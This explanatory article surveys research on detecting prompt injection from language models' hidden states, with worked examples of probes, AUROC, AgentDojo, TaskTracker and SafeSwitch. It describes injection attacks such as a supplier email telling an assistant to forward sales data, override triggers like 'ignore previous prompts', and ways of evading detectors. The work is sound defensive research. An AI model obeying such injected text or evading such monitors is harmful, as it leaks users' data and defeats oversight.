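# Do language models internally register prompt injection? Probing hidden states for signs of an attack

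## Prompt injection, hidden states and linear probes

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, hoping to divert it from the user's task. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier, and the message ends with an instruction for the assistant to search the mailbox for the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it leaks company data, and its summary may still look normal. Researchers want to know whether such an instruction leaves a readable trace in the model's intermediate computations, even when the answer shows no sign of it.

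*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running series of posts by the programmer who named the attack in 2022, uses nearly the same example. The supplier's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives through outside content such as a web page, an email or a tool result. In a direct injection, the hostile text is in the user's own prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. An attacker can hide instructions from human visitors on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve them, or email them to the system.

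### One stream of tokens

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model has no separate categories for data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it.

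The developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email all enter that one sequence. Developers mark off the parts with role tags. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model should respond to text tagged as the user's, but treat text tagged as a tool's output as information and never as a command. But the tags are tokens too, and although training makes a model more likely to respect them, nothing in the usual architecture forces it to. *ASIDE* (2025) traces the problem to the first step, where an ordinary model converts a word into the same vector whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document. It proposes rotating the vectors of the data so that the two kinds of text differ from the first layer onward.

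No mechanism guarantees that a model separates instructions from data, but a trained model may still do so to some degree. Researchers can measure that degree with probes, which use the model's internal states, or from outside the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines separation and gives a proxy measure that doesn't require access to internal states.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is a different attack. In a jailbreak, someone tries to get past the model's safety training, and the problem is the content of the request. An injected instruction can be harmless in itself. For example, a user may legitimately ask the assistant to forward the sales figures, but the same sentence in a supplier's email is an attack because the supplier has no authority to give that instruction. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues,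 2024) therefore counts any instruction that a model takes from external data as a security failure, even a benign one. Willison describes a case with no attacker, in which a demonstration chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a witty gerbil because the software documentation it had retrieved contained a sample command asking for one.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since an injection can carry a jailbreak, but they call for different detectors. Willison warned in 2024 that a product trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through the injected line about the sales figures. The warning also applies to a probe trained on harmful text.

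### Hidden states and the probe

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. If h(t, l) is the vector for token t after layer l, and u(t, l+1) is the next layer's output for that token, then

h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + u(t, l+1)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines open models including Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and GLM-5.2, which has 78.

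Within each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens. In the usual design, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's hidden state is the natural place to look because it can draw on the whole input, and the model computes the first word of its answer from it. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the last token's hidden state before and after the model takes in the external text. Dong and colleagues read the state just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the email case, the assistant has by then read the supplier's whole message but has not yet started the summary or called the tool that forwards mail.

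A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes one hidden state h and returns a score z, which a second formula converts into a probability:

z = w·h + b

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. For example, if a hidden state has just two numbers, h = (1.5, −0.5), and the probe has w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe estimates an 88% probability of an injection.

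To train the probe, researchers run the model on texts with and without injections, record the hidden states and label them 1 or 0 respectively. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −ln σ(z) for an injected text and −ln(1 − σ(z)) for a clean one. The loss for the toy example is 0.13 if its text contained an injection and 2.13 if it did not, so confident mistakes change the weights most. The language model stays unchanged. Dong and colleagues train a separate probe at every layer, so they can also see at which layer the signal is clearest.

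Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier might compute whether the text contains an attack from other information in the vector, even if the model had not. A weighted sum can compute much less, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already encoded the relevant information along a single direction.

A probe on a vector of several thousand numbers has several thousand weights, enough to memorise a small training set. Its results therefore count as evidence only on held-out data, meaning texts not used in training, and it matters how much those texts differ from the training texts. If the same attack wording appears in both sets, the probe may succeed by matching the wording, which is one of several shortcuts a probe can learn. Dong and colleagues guard against this by splitting their data by condition, where each condition is a combination of simulated application,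 attack and agent instruction. They train on eight of the 92 conditions, and their strictest test set consists of 16 in which all three elements are new to the probe. Abdelnabi and colleagues train on ordinary injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and include jailbreaks and malicious requests only in the validation and test data.

### AUROC and false alarms

Most of this literature reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen clean text. If a detector gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the attack at 0.4 paired with the clean text at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and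 a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks injected texts above clean ones. A working detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and even one that ranks well can make many errors if the threshold is poorly placed. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example misses one attack in three and flags one clean text in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every attack, but the false alarm remains. Scores can also drift when a new kind of mail arrives. Suppose the detector starts receiving newsletters full of requests to click and reply, and the clean ones score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 while the injected ones score above 0.9. The AUROC on that mail is 1.0, but a threshold fixed at 0.5 flags every message.

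False alarms are a bigger problem when injections are rare. A detector that flags 90% of injected emails and 5% of clean ones has an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. On 10,000 emails, a fifth of which contain injections, it raises 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones. In a real inbox, perhaps one message in a thousand contains an injection. On 10,000 emails at that rate, the same detector raises nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, even though its AUROC is unchanged. Research datasets are much closer to the first case. In the splits that Dong and colleagues report for GLM-5.2, between 16% and 25% of the points follow an injected tool result.

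### Present, encoded, recognised, resisted

The supplier's email raises four separate questions. Does the text contain an injection? Do the hidden states encode it, meaning that a probe can tell injected from clean texts outside its training data? Does the model identify the line as an attack, in its written reasoning or some other readable report? Does it resist, by finishing the summary or declining, without forwarding anything? A high AUROC on unseen texts addresses the second question, but it doesn't establish that the model recognises the attack or will resist it.

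An injection can be present and leave no usable trace. The line might be in a language that the model handles badly, or in a cipher that it cannot unpack. The hidden states will still differ somehow from those for the clean email, because any change in the input changes them, but the difference need have nothing in common with the one that other injections cause, and a probe would then do no better than chance. (A failed probe is weak evidence in any case: the information may sit at another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.)

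If the probe gives 0.95 while the assistant's written reasoning lists the forwarding as the next item of the job, that would be encoding without recognition. Whether such a state counts as "awareness" is a separate question. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reserves that word for a functional capacity to represent and reason about one's own states and surroundings. Even an assistant that recognizes the injection may not resist it. It could write that the email contains a suspicious instruction and then forward the figures anyway.

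A failed attack does not show whether the model resisted it, or why. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist. It may perceive that the text came from a tool and so carries no authority, or it may have memorised that requests of this type, such as sending off a file of passwords, are usually attacks. The second kind of resistance fails when the attacker thinks of something new. An attack can also fail without any resistance, as when an assistant tries to forward the figures but gets the address wrong.

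A probe's training labels determine what it predicts. Dong and colleagues label a point as positive when the latest tool result contains an injected attack, regardless of what the agent does next, and call this condition exposure. A probe trained on whether the agent later obeyed the injection would predict behaviour instead, so its AUROC would not be comparable with theirs.

### AgentDojo

Much of the later evidence comes from agents, models that call tools such as a mail client or a banking interface on a user's behalf. Many of these experiments use the simulated environment introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four applications, each with dummy data, a list of user tasks and a list of attacker tasks.

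| Application | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs | Example of an attacker task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a phishing link to a colleague |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

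The first version has 629 security cases, made by pairing every user task with every attacker task in the same application. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. The attack text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have put it and where the user's task will lead the agent to look, such as the body of an email. Program code then checks the final state of the application for signs that the attack succeeded, such as a money transfer or a sent email. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

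The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. It depends on the attack as well as the model. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-4o, an injected message succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed "the model" and in 23.7% when it addressed "Claude". A low rate can also reflect the agent's inability to do the attacker's task rather than resistance to the attack. One travel task, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded, often because the agent managed only one of the two. With AgentDojo, researchers can check whether the agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it as an ordinary user request.

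Debenedetti and colleagues also tested several defences, including a separate text classifier that scanned every tool result and stopped the agent when it detected an injection. The classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed markedly fewer user tasks.

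## Detecting a change of task before and after the model reads external text

A text classifier like the one tested in AgentDojo has to classify a tool result as an attack or not from its wording alone. Abdelnabi and colleagues expected this to be hard to do reliably, because instructions have no fixed grammar and ordinary text contains many that aren't meant as commands to a model. Whether a text works as an instruction can also depend on the model. For example, a line in base64, an encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits, works only on a model that can decode it. Their method, TaskTracker, presented at the SaTML security conference in 2025, therefore measures how the model itself reacts by comparing its hidden state before and after it reads the external text.

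They call it task drift when a model departs from the user's task because of instructions in external data. An external text is "poisoned" if it contains an injected task and "clean" if it doesn't. The injected task usually consists of a trigger, which urges the model to obey, and a payload, which specifies what to do. In the supplier's email, "ignore your earlier instructions" would be the trigger and "forward the sales figures" the payload.

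### Two hidden states and their difference

Abdelnabi and colleagues start with the user's request alone. They put it inside a prompt that asks the model, before it answers, to list every request it has received and is about to carry out. This eliciting prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". They record the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, without letting the model complete the sentence.

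They then repeat the reading with the external text added. In the email example, the first reading covers only the request for a summary, and the second covers the request and the supplier's message. Both inputs end with the same words, so the last token is the same each time, and any difference between its two states comes from what the model read earlier. For each layer l, they subtract one state from the other:

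Δ(l) = h_after(l) − h_before(l)

This difference is the activation delta. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and is (0.4, 1.0) after the model reads only the request. A clean email might then move it to (0.6, 1.1), a delta of (0.2, 0.1), while a poisoned email might move it to (1.5, 0.3), a delta of (1.1, −0.7). A probe can learn to tell these two kinds of delta apart.

The subtraction is useful because no training set could cover every request a user might make. A request to translate and a request to summarise put the model in different states before it reads the external text, so each request serves as its own baseline. The comparison also stays within one conversation, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Probes for agents often compare different moments of a run, which lets them predict the label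 from position and text length.

The simpler of the two classifiers is a logistic regression, the kind of linear probe described above, applied to the delta from one layer. The alternative is a small neural network that takes the hidden states from a range of layers and turns them into a new vector of 1,024 numbers, an embedding. It learns from triplets, each consisting of a request alone, the same request with a clean text, and a request with a poisoned text. If d_clean is the squared distance between the embeddings of the request alone and the clean example, and d_poisoned is the squared distance between those of the request alone and the poisoned example, the triplet loss is

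loss = max(0, d_clean − d_poisoned + 0.3)

The loss is zero once the poisoned example is at least 0.3 farther from the request than the clean one. If d_clean = 0.2, for example, the loss is zero when d_poisoned = 1.3. When d_poisoned = 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes the poisoned example farther away. The network generalised badly when Abdelnabi and colleagues paired each clean example only with its own poisoned version, so they searched batches of 2,500 examples for poisoned ones that the network still placed too close to the request. To classify a new text, they compute its distance from the request and compare it with a threshold.

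The distance also shows how the signal changes word by word. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance over 2,300 poisoned examples rose when the injected instruction began and kept growing as the model read more of it. In a clean example, the distance fluctuated within a lower range.

Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the lists models wrote were an unreliable way to check for an injected task. Models often gave generic entries such as "I will understand the context" and sometimes invented tasks. When the user asked how long humans had shaped the Amazon, one model listed that question but also proposed to identify key figures and discoveries, which nobody had requested. Even an accurate list would not show that the model recognized an attack, because the model is prompted to list its requests, not to identify threats.

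In a test on Mistral 7B, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that detection also worked without the eliciting prompt. New linear probes trained on states recorded without it reached AUROCs of 0.995 to 0.999 at the four layers they tested beyond the first. The triplet network was less robust. It reached 0.990 on layer 15 alone, but only 0.604 on a combination of the later layers, where it had scored 0.994 with the prompt. Without the prompt, detection adds almost no computation, because the model already computes these states while producing its answer. With the prompt, each check requires two extra passes over the input, one of them short, but no text generation.

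### Training on harmless instructions

The dataset has more than 500,000 instances. For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues took paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. The user's task was either one of those questions or a general request, such as a summary or a translation. To make a poisoned version, they inserted another task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph, in equal proportions. The inserted tasks were trivia questions, language tasks and everyday instructions, and GPT-4 wrote 542 triggers for them. The training set has 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned ones.

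The test payloads included programming tasks as well as the jailbreaks and malicious requests held back from training, and many of the test triggers imitated known attacks such as "ignore previous prompts". The probe could not have learned what harmful text looks like from this training set. However, attacks were not kept entirely out of development, because the researchers used a validation set containing other jailbreaks and malicious prompts to choose which version of the triplet network to keep.

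Length was another possible shortcut, because inserting a task makes a paragraph longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues took the clean test texts from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose entries typically run to several paragraphs. They inserted the malicious and programming instructions into shorter SQuAD passages, and the long jailbreaks into HotpotQA texts. A probe that had only learned to call longer texts poisoned would have done badly. The test set has 31,134 examples of each kind. In some of them, the user asks for two things, which never happens in training.

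A much smaller training set would have been enough. With 5% of the data, about 40,000 instances, a linear probe still reached 0.9986.

### Results by layer

All six models are open and now old. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B date from 2023, and the other four date from 2024. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave each model a single request and a text, and did not run the models as agents over many tool calls.

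| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.994 |

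The table gives the AUROC of the linear probes on the test set. At the first layer (layer 0), the probes do only somewhat better than chance. By layer 7 the AUROC is above 0.95 for every model, and at each model's best layer it is at least 0.994. So in the email example, the model would usually have encoded the difference between a clean and a poisoned message well before its final layer, and before it wrote a word.

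Llama-3 70B has 80 layers, and the later ones gave a weaker signal. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.994 at layer 31 to 0.963 at layer 47 and 0.933 at layer 79. The triplet network scored 0.987 on layers 1 to 15 but only 0.833 on layers 32 to 47. Abdelnabi and colleagues do not explain the decline. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar peak in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B with a different detector, and suggest that deeper layers may add noise or information less specific to the task. A team building such a probe has to choose the layer by testing, because the last one may give a weaker signal.

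### Comparison with text classifiers

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their Phi-3 14B probe with two classifiers that work on the text itself, Meta's open model Prompt Guard and Microsoft's proprietary service Prompt Shields. They tested on the public set described above and a private collection of about 13,000 instances.

| Detector | Public test set | Non-public test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
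| TaskTracker, retrained | – | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

The non-public set was much more varied. It included documents of over 10,000 tokens, several languages, encoded text, program code, synthetic emails, tool use and very subtle injections. An AUROC of 0.996 means that the probe puts about four in every thousand pairs of clean and poisoned texts in the wrong order, while 0.934 means about 66 in a thousand. The probe, though near-perfect on new attacks, therefore did worse on new kinds of document.

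Prompt Shields had an advantage on the non-public set because its training data resembled that set. Once Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained their probe on the same data, it outperformed Prompt Shields, putting 11 pairs in a thousand in the wrong order. This suggests that the hidden states contained the information and that the original probe had not learned to detect it in such documents. Outsiders cannot check the result because the researchers could not release the test set. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which also makes Prompt Shields.

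The toolkit on Microsoft's *TaskTracker* page includes the original probes, so outsiders can test them. Wen and colleagues did so while evaluating a competing detector of their own. They inserted instructions into Wikipedia and news articles and measured the share of texts each detector classified correctly. TaskTracker scored 96% on one combination of articles and instructions and 89% to 95% on three others.

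TaskTracker did much worse when the injected instruction closely resembled the user's, with an accuracy of about 71% in each of two such tests. In one, the user asked for a translation of the news into Chinese, and the injected instruction was to translate it into Japanese. In the other, the user asked for a step-by-step guide to solving a problem, and the injected instruction was to list common mistakes.

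Abdelnabi and colleagues had run nearly the same translation test and got a very different result. They paired requests to convert a text into one language with injected requests to convert it into another, and the Phi-3 3.8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more at all five layers they reported. Both results can be right, because a probe could score poisoned texts higher than clean ones and still leave many of them below a threshold chosen on other data. Missing those texts would be a real weakness in an email assistant, because an attacker who guesses that the user wants a summary could inject a request for a slightly different summary.

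### What the controls rule out

High scores on these test sets could mean that the model registers an injected instruction as a new task, but they could also come from other changes to the text. For example, inserting a programming exercise into a Wikipedia passage abruptly changes the subject and adds a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several controls to separate these possibilities.

In the on-topic control, the user's question and the injected question were both SQuAD questions about the same paragraph. The injection began "Now also please answer the following:", and the clean examples were ordinary paragraphs with one question from the user. The Phi-3 3.8B probe scored 0.98 at layer 0 and between 0.991 and 0.999 at the later layers tested. A sudden change of subject therefore can't be the whole signal. (The paper prints the same five figures for this control and for the translation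 test, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

Even with the on-topic control, the poisoned paragraphs contained an extra question and the clean ones did not. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each question as part of the prose and added it to the clean paragraph. For example, a poisoned text might include an instruction to answer what the capital of France is, while its clean counterpart might include a remark that the reader may be wondering about the capital and that it is Paris. On Phi-3 3.8B, the two versions were barely distinguishable at the early layers, with an AUROC of 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7, but almost perfectly distinguishable later, with 0.989 at layer 15 and 0.997 at layer 23.

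This rules out the topic and the presence of the question as explanations for the signal in the later layers, but not phrasing. Every poisoned text addressed a command to the reader and no clean text did, so a probe that responds to commands in general would pass. Such a probe would raise false alarms in a real mailbox, where colleagues often ask one another to do things.

The WildChat control tests whether command-like text is enough by itself. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so it is full of requests to a chatbot. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave 1,000 of these conversations to Mixtral 8x7B as external text to summarise, using three versions of the task. The mildest only stated that the text was a conversation. The next put delimiters around the text and told the model not to follow any instructions inside. The strongest repeated this order in capital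 letters and emphasised that the model should only summarise the requests, not answer them.

The table below shows the average distances that the triplet network gave these conversations and other texts. The number after each ± sign measures the spread of the distances.

| External text given to Mixtral 8x7B | Distance from the user's request |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.55 ± 0.19 |
| Injection with a trigger | 1.57 ± 0.16 |
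| Injection introduced only by "please answer the following" | 1.35 ± 0.17 |
| The same kind of injection in another language | 1.20 ± 0.24 |
| Chat transcript, mildest task | 1.15 ± 0.31 |
| Chat transcript, order to ignore instructions | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Chat transcript, strongest order | 0.54 ± 0.20 |

All three versions of the test used the same kind of external text, yet the strongest instruction brought the distance down to the level of clean text. A detector that only reacted to requests in the transcript would have given a high value each time. The result supports the idea that the signal depends on how the model treats the requests in its context. It also shows a practical problem, because when a user asks for a summary of a chat log without any special warning, the distance is much closer to that of an attack than to that of clean text.

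The WildChat result has another possible explanation. The network compares the state after the transcript with a baseline, the state after the user's task alone. The strongest version of the task already includes a long passage about instructions and requests, which may have moved the baseline closer to the state after the transcript. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured only distances in this test, on a single model, so it doesn't establish that Mixtral would have followed fewer of the embedded requests.

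Translated injections test whether the network is responding to particular English words. Abdelnabi and colleagues translated 100 injected trivia questions, and the phrase that introduced them, into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Arabic, and left the rest of the text in English. The distance fell slightly, from 1.35 to 1.20, but remained well above the clean value, so the English wording can account for only a small part of the signal.

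The trigger phrase before an injection affects the measured distance more on some models than on others. When the trigger was only the plain phrase "please answer the following", the average distance on Llama-3 8B fell from 1.30 to 0.67, compared with 0.20 for clean text, while on Mixtral and Mistral it fell only slightly. Abdelnabi and colleagues could not tell whether the network generalised poorly to weakly phrased injections or the models attended less to them.

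On some models, the long jailbreak injections also produced a weaker signal, with smaller distances than the shorter malicious requests, possibly because a short command stands out more from the surrounding text. An attacker might exploit this by padding an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues also wrote two injections by hand to try to evade the detector. One ordered the model to carry out the task but never mention it, and the other claimed to be a necessary step in the user's original task. On all three models tested, the distances stayed far above those of clean text. Two handwritten attacks are a weak test of a security measure, and the researchers were already running a public competition in which outsiders could attack this and other defences.

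### Executed and unexecuted injections

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether the distance differed between injected tasks that succeeded and those that failed. They ran the poisoned examples without the eliciting prompt, let each model answer once, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into three groups. The model either carried out the injected task at least partly, mentioned it and refused, or showed no reaction to it in its answer. The average distances in the three groups were comparable.

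This is useful for a detector, which can raise an alarm whether or not the attack will work. It also means that a large distance is not a sign that the model will resist the attack. In the email example, an assistant that forwards the sales figures and one that warns the user about the suspicious line might produce the same distance.

The result is in tension with another claim by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Largely because of the WildChat test, they suggest that their method detects instructions that a model is likely to attend to, and perhaps those it is more likely to execute. If so, the distance should be smaller when the model ignores an injection. The refusals are easy to reconcile with a signal of attention, because a model has to process an instruction to refuse it, but answers with no trace of the injection are harder to explain.

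There are three reasons not to treat these results as a refutation. First, each model answered only once, and Abdelnabi and colleagues note that a model that ignored the injection might have followed it on another attempt. Second, the distances and the answers came from different prompts. Under the eliciting prompt, the model has to list its requests, which may draw its attention to an instruction it would otherwise ignore. Third, the triplet network was trained only to separate poisoned from clean texts. Its loss drops to zero once they are far enough apart, so training did not encourage it to preserve a difference between successful and failed injections. The hidden states might contain that difference even though the distance does not show it.

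Other detectors do give different readings for successful and failed attacks, but the direction of the difference varies. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared several detectors on a Qwen and a Gemma model. The probe by Dong and colleagues for injection exposure in agents was better at detecting successful attacks, whereas two detectors fitted to the presence of an injection or to attack-related concepts were better at detecting failed ones. The comparable distances in TaskTracker may therefore reflect its network and training data rather than a general property of hidden states.

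The executed and unexecuted cases give good evidence that the models encode an injection whether or not they follow it. The narrower claim about attention is supported mainly by the WildChat test and remains a plausible hypothesis. Testing it directly would require varying how likely a model is to follow the same injected text, counting how often it does so, and checking whether the signal changes accordingly.

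### What the activations capture

Abdelnabi and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. The activations may represent the meaning of the tasks, so that a second task moves them away from the first. They may instead reflect structure, such as a shift from descriptive sentences to a command in the middle of a document. Earlier research makes both plausible. Researchers have extracted vectors representing a task from a model's activations and used them to make the model perform that task on new inputs, and others have recovered topics and syntax from activations.

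Abdelnabi and colleagues think that structure may be the better explanation because drift is already detectable in early layers. But in their control with naturally phrased questions, a command and a remark containing the same question were barely distinguishable in the early layers, and only the later layers separated them. The early layers may well register that a question was added, and the later ones that someone wants it answered. None of the experiments identifies the feature that the probes use, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that "it is still unclear what these activations really capture".

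## Separate signals for recognising a harmful request and for complying with it

TaskTracker's single score was about the same whether a model carried out an injected task or ignored it, so predicting what a model will do may need a second measurement. For *SafeSwitch*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to estimate whether a request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply. When the two together predict a harmful answer, the system swaps the model's output layer for one that makes refusals more likely. They first posted the paper in February 2025 as *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* and revised it that September.

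Here the harmful request comes from the user, who might ask how to deflate a bus tyre and get away, and not from instructions hidden in data. The two-part design also applies to prompt injection, because a monitor for the email assistant could estimate separately whether the supplier's message contains an injection and whether the assistant will follow it.

The trained probes carry over less easily to prompt injection. A probe for harmful requests is unlikely to react to an injected instruction to forward the sales figures. The compliance probe predicts whether the model will answer or refuse, but an assistant refuses nothing whether it obeys the injection or ignores it and writes the summary. Refusal is also a poor remedy for injection, since any outsider could then block the user's task by sending a suspicious email. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* applies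 a linear classifier on one layer to both prompt injection and toxic text, but success on each task would not show that a probe trained on one works on the other.

### Two boundaries in the hidden states

Han and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of safe and harmful requests and sorted the results into three groups: safe requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. To plot the hidden states, they reduced each vector of 4,096 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then drew two lines on the plot using support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups by the widest possible gap. One line separated safe from harmful requests, and the other separated refusals from compliance.

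The three groups overlapped at layer 8 but separated in deeper layers, where the two lines became nearly perpendicular. There, a request's position relative to one line indicates whether it is harmful, and its position relative to the other indicates whether the model will refuse it. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and Ministral-8B. They concluded that the models identify harmful requests and decide whether to refuse them through largely independent processes.

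They call the first signal the model's "recognition" of unsafe instructions, but detecting it with an outside classifier shows only that the model encodes harmfulness.

### Multiplying the two probabilities

The lines on the plot were not accurate enough for a detector, so Han and colleagues trained probes on the full hidden states. A harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it, and they multiply the two estimates:

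p(unsafe response) = p(unsafe instruction) × p(compliance)

Suppose the first probe gives the question about the bus tyre a 0.9 probability of being harmful. If the second probe gives a 0.3 probability that the model will comply, the product is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so SafeSwitch does not intervene, as the model will probably refuse without help. If the probability of compliance is 0.8, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and SafeSwitch intervenes.

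A request that is probably harmless and that the model will probably answer could also score 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Only the separate scores distinguish this case from the harmful request that the model is about to refuse. If each probe gives 0.7, both conditions are rated more likely than not, but the product is 0.49, which falls below the threshold, so nothing happens. Multiplying the scores is strictly correct only if the second probe estimates compliance on the assumption that the request is harmful, or if the two probes' uncertainties are unrelated.

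Han and colleagues trained the probes on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 45 categories, some disguised with jailbreak techniques. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a harmless sentence with the same structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. The researchers added questions from SQuAD, which brought the dataset to 11,000 instructions, and used 80% of them for training. A second language model judged whether each answer complied.

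The harmless requests match the sentence structure of the harmful originals, so a probe can't rely on structure, but the subject and vocabulary still differ. Han and colleagues accepted this because GPT-4o had difficulty writing harmless versions that stayed close to the originals. A probe could therefore learn to predict the harmful label from words such as "poison".

The probes are small neural networks with one intermediate layer of 64 units, so they can compute more than a linear probe's weighted sum. When Han and colleagues trained a single probe to predict harmful answers directly from Llama's last layer, adding the intermediate layer raised the score only slightly, from 84.20 to 85.44.

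### Predictions before and after the first words

These scores are F1 values, which combine precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the probe catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe with 95% precision and 85% recall has an F1 of about 90%. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common harmful answers are, so it can't be compared with TaskTracker's AUROCs.

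On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the last few layers reached an F1 above 85% before the model had generated a word. The two-part probe beat the direct one by at least four points. After the model had generated three tokens, its F1 rose above 90% on Llama and above 87% on the other models.

The generated tokens improved the compliance probe but made the instruction probe worse. Whether a request is harmful depends only on the request, so the start of an answer adds irrelevant information. Compliance depends on what the model is about to write, and the first few words are a strong clue. Han and colleagues therefore read the instruction probe before generation and the compliance probe after three tokens. Some of the compliance probe's improvement is easy to explain, since a refusal may already have begun with "I can't" by then. The score after three tokens is therefore weaker evidence than the score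 before generation that hidden states signal compliance in advance.

*Bleeding Pathways* reports a related decline, in which hidden states for safe and harmful responses become harder to separate as generation continues. Although this result concerns responses and the instruction probe concerns the request, both suggest measuring harmfulness early.

For Llama, a curve fitted to the results levels off at an F1 of about 91% as computation increases, even though the measurements include hidden states from the end of the answer. By then the model has already complied or refused, so the remaining errors cannot all come from the difficulty of predicting its behaviour.

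The probes did worst on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. One missed request was for a sign advertising Shinto, which SORRY-Bench counts as potentially inappropriate. Whether such a sign is harmful is a policy decision, and the probe had to learn the benchmark's policy. Another missed message combined requests for an explanation of quantum computers, some code and an insulting remark about someone's parenting. This failure most resembles prompt injection, where an attacker's instruction usually sits among harmless text.

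The probes also raised false alarms about discrimination under the Jim Crow laws, bombing an enemy base in a video game and killing a mosquito. These errors fit the suspicion that the instruction probe relies partly on alarming words. The compliance probe made a different kind of error when a user asked for a toxic remark in a style that replaces letters with digits. It wrongly predicted that the model would answer, although the instruction probe correctly classified the request as harmful.

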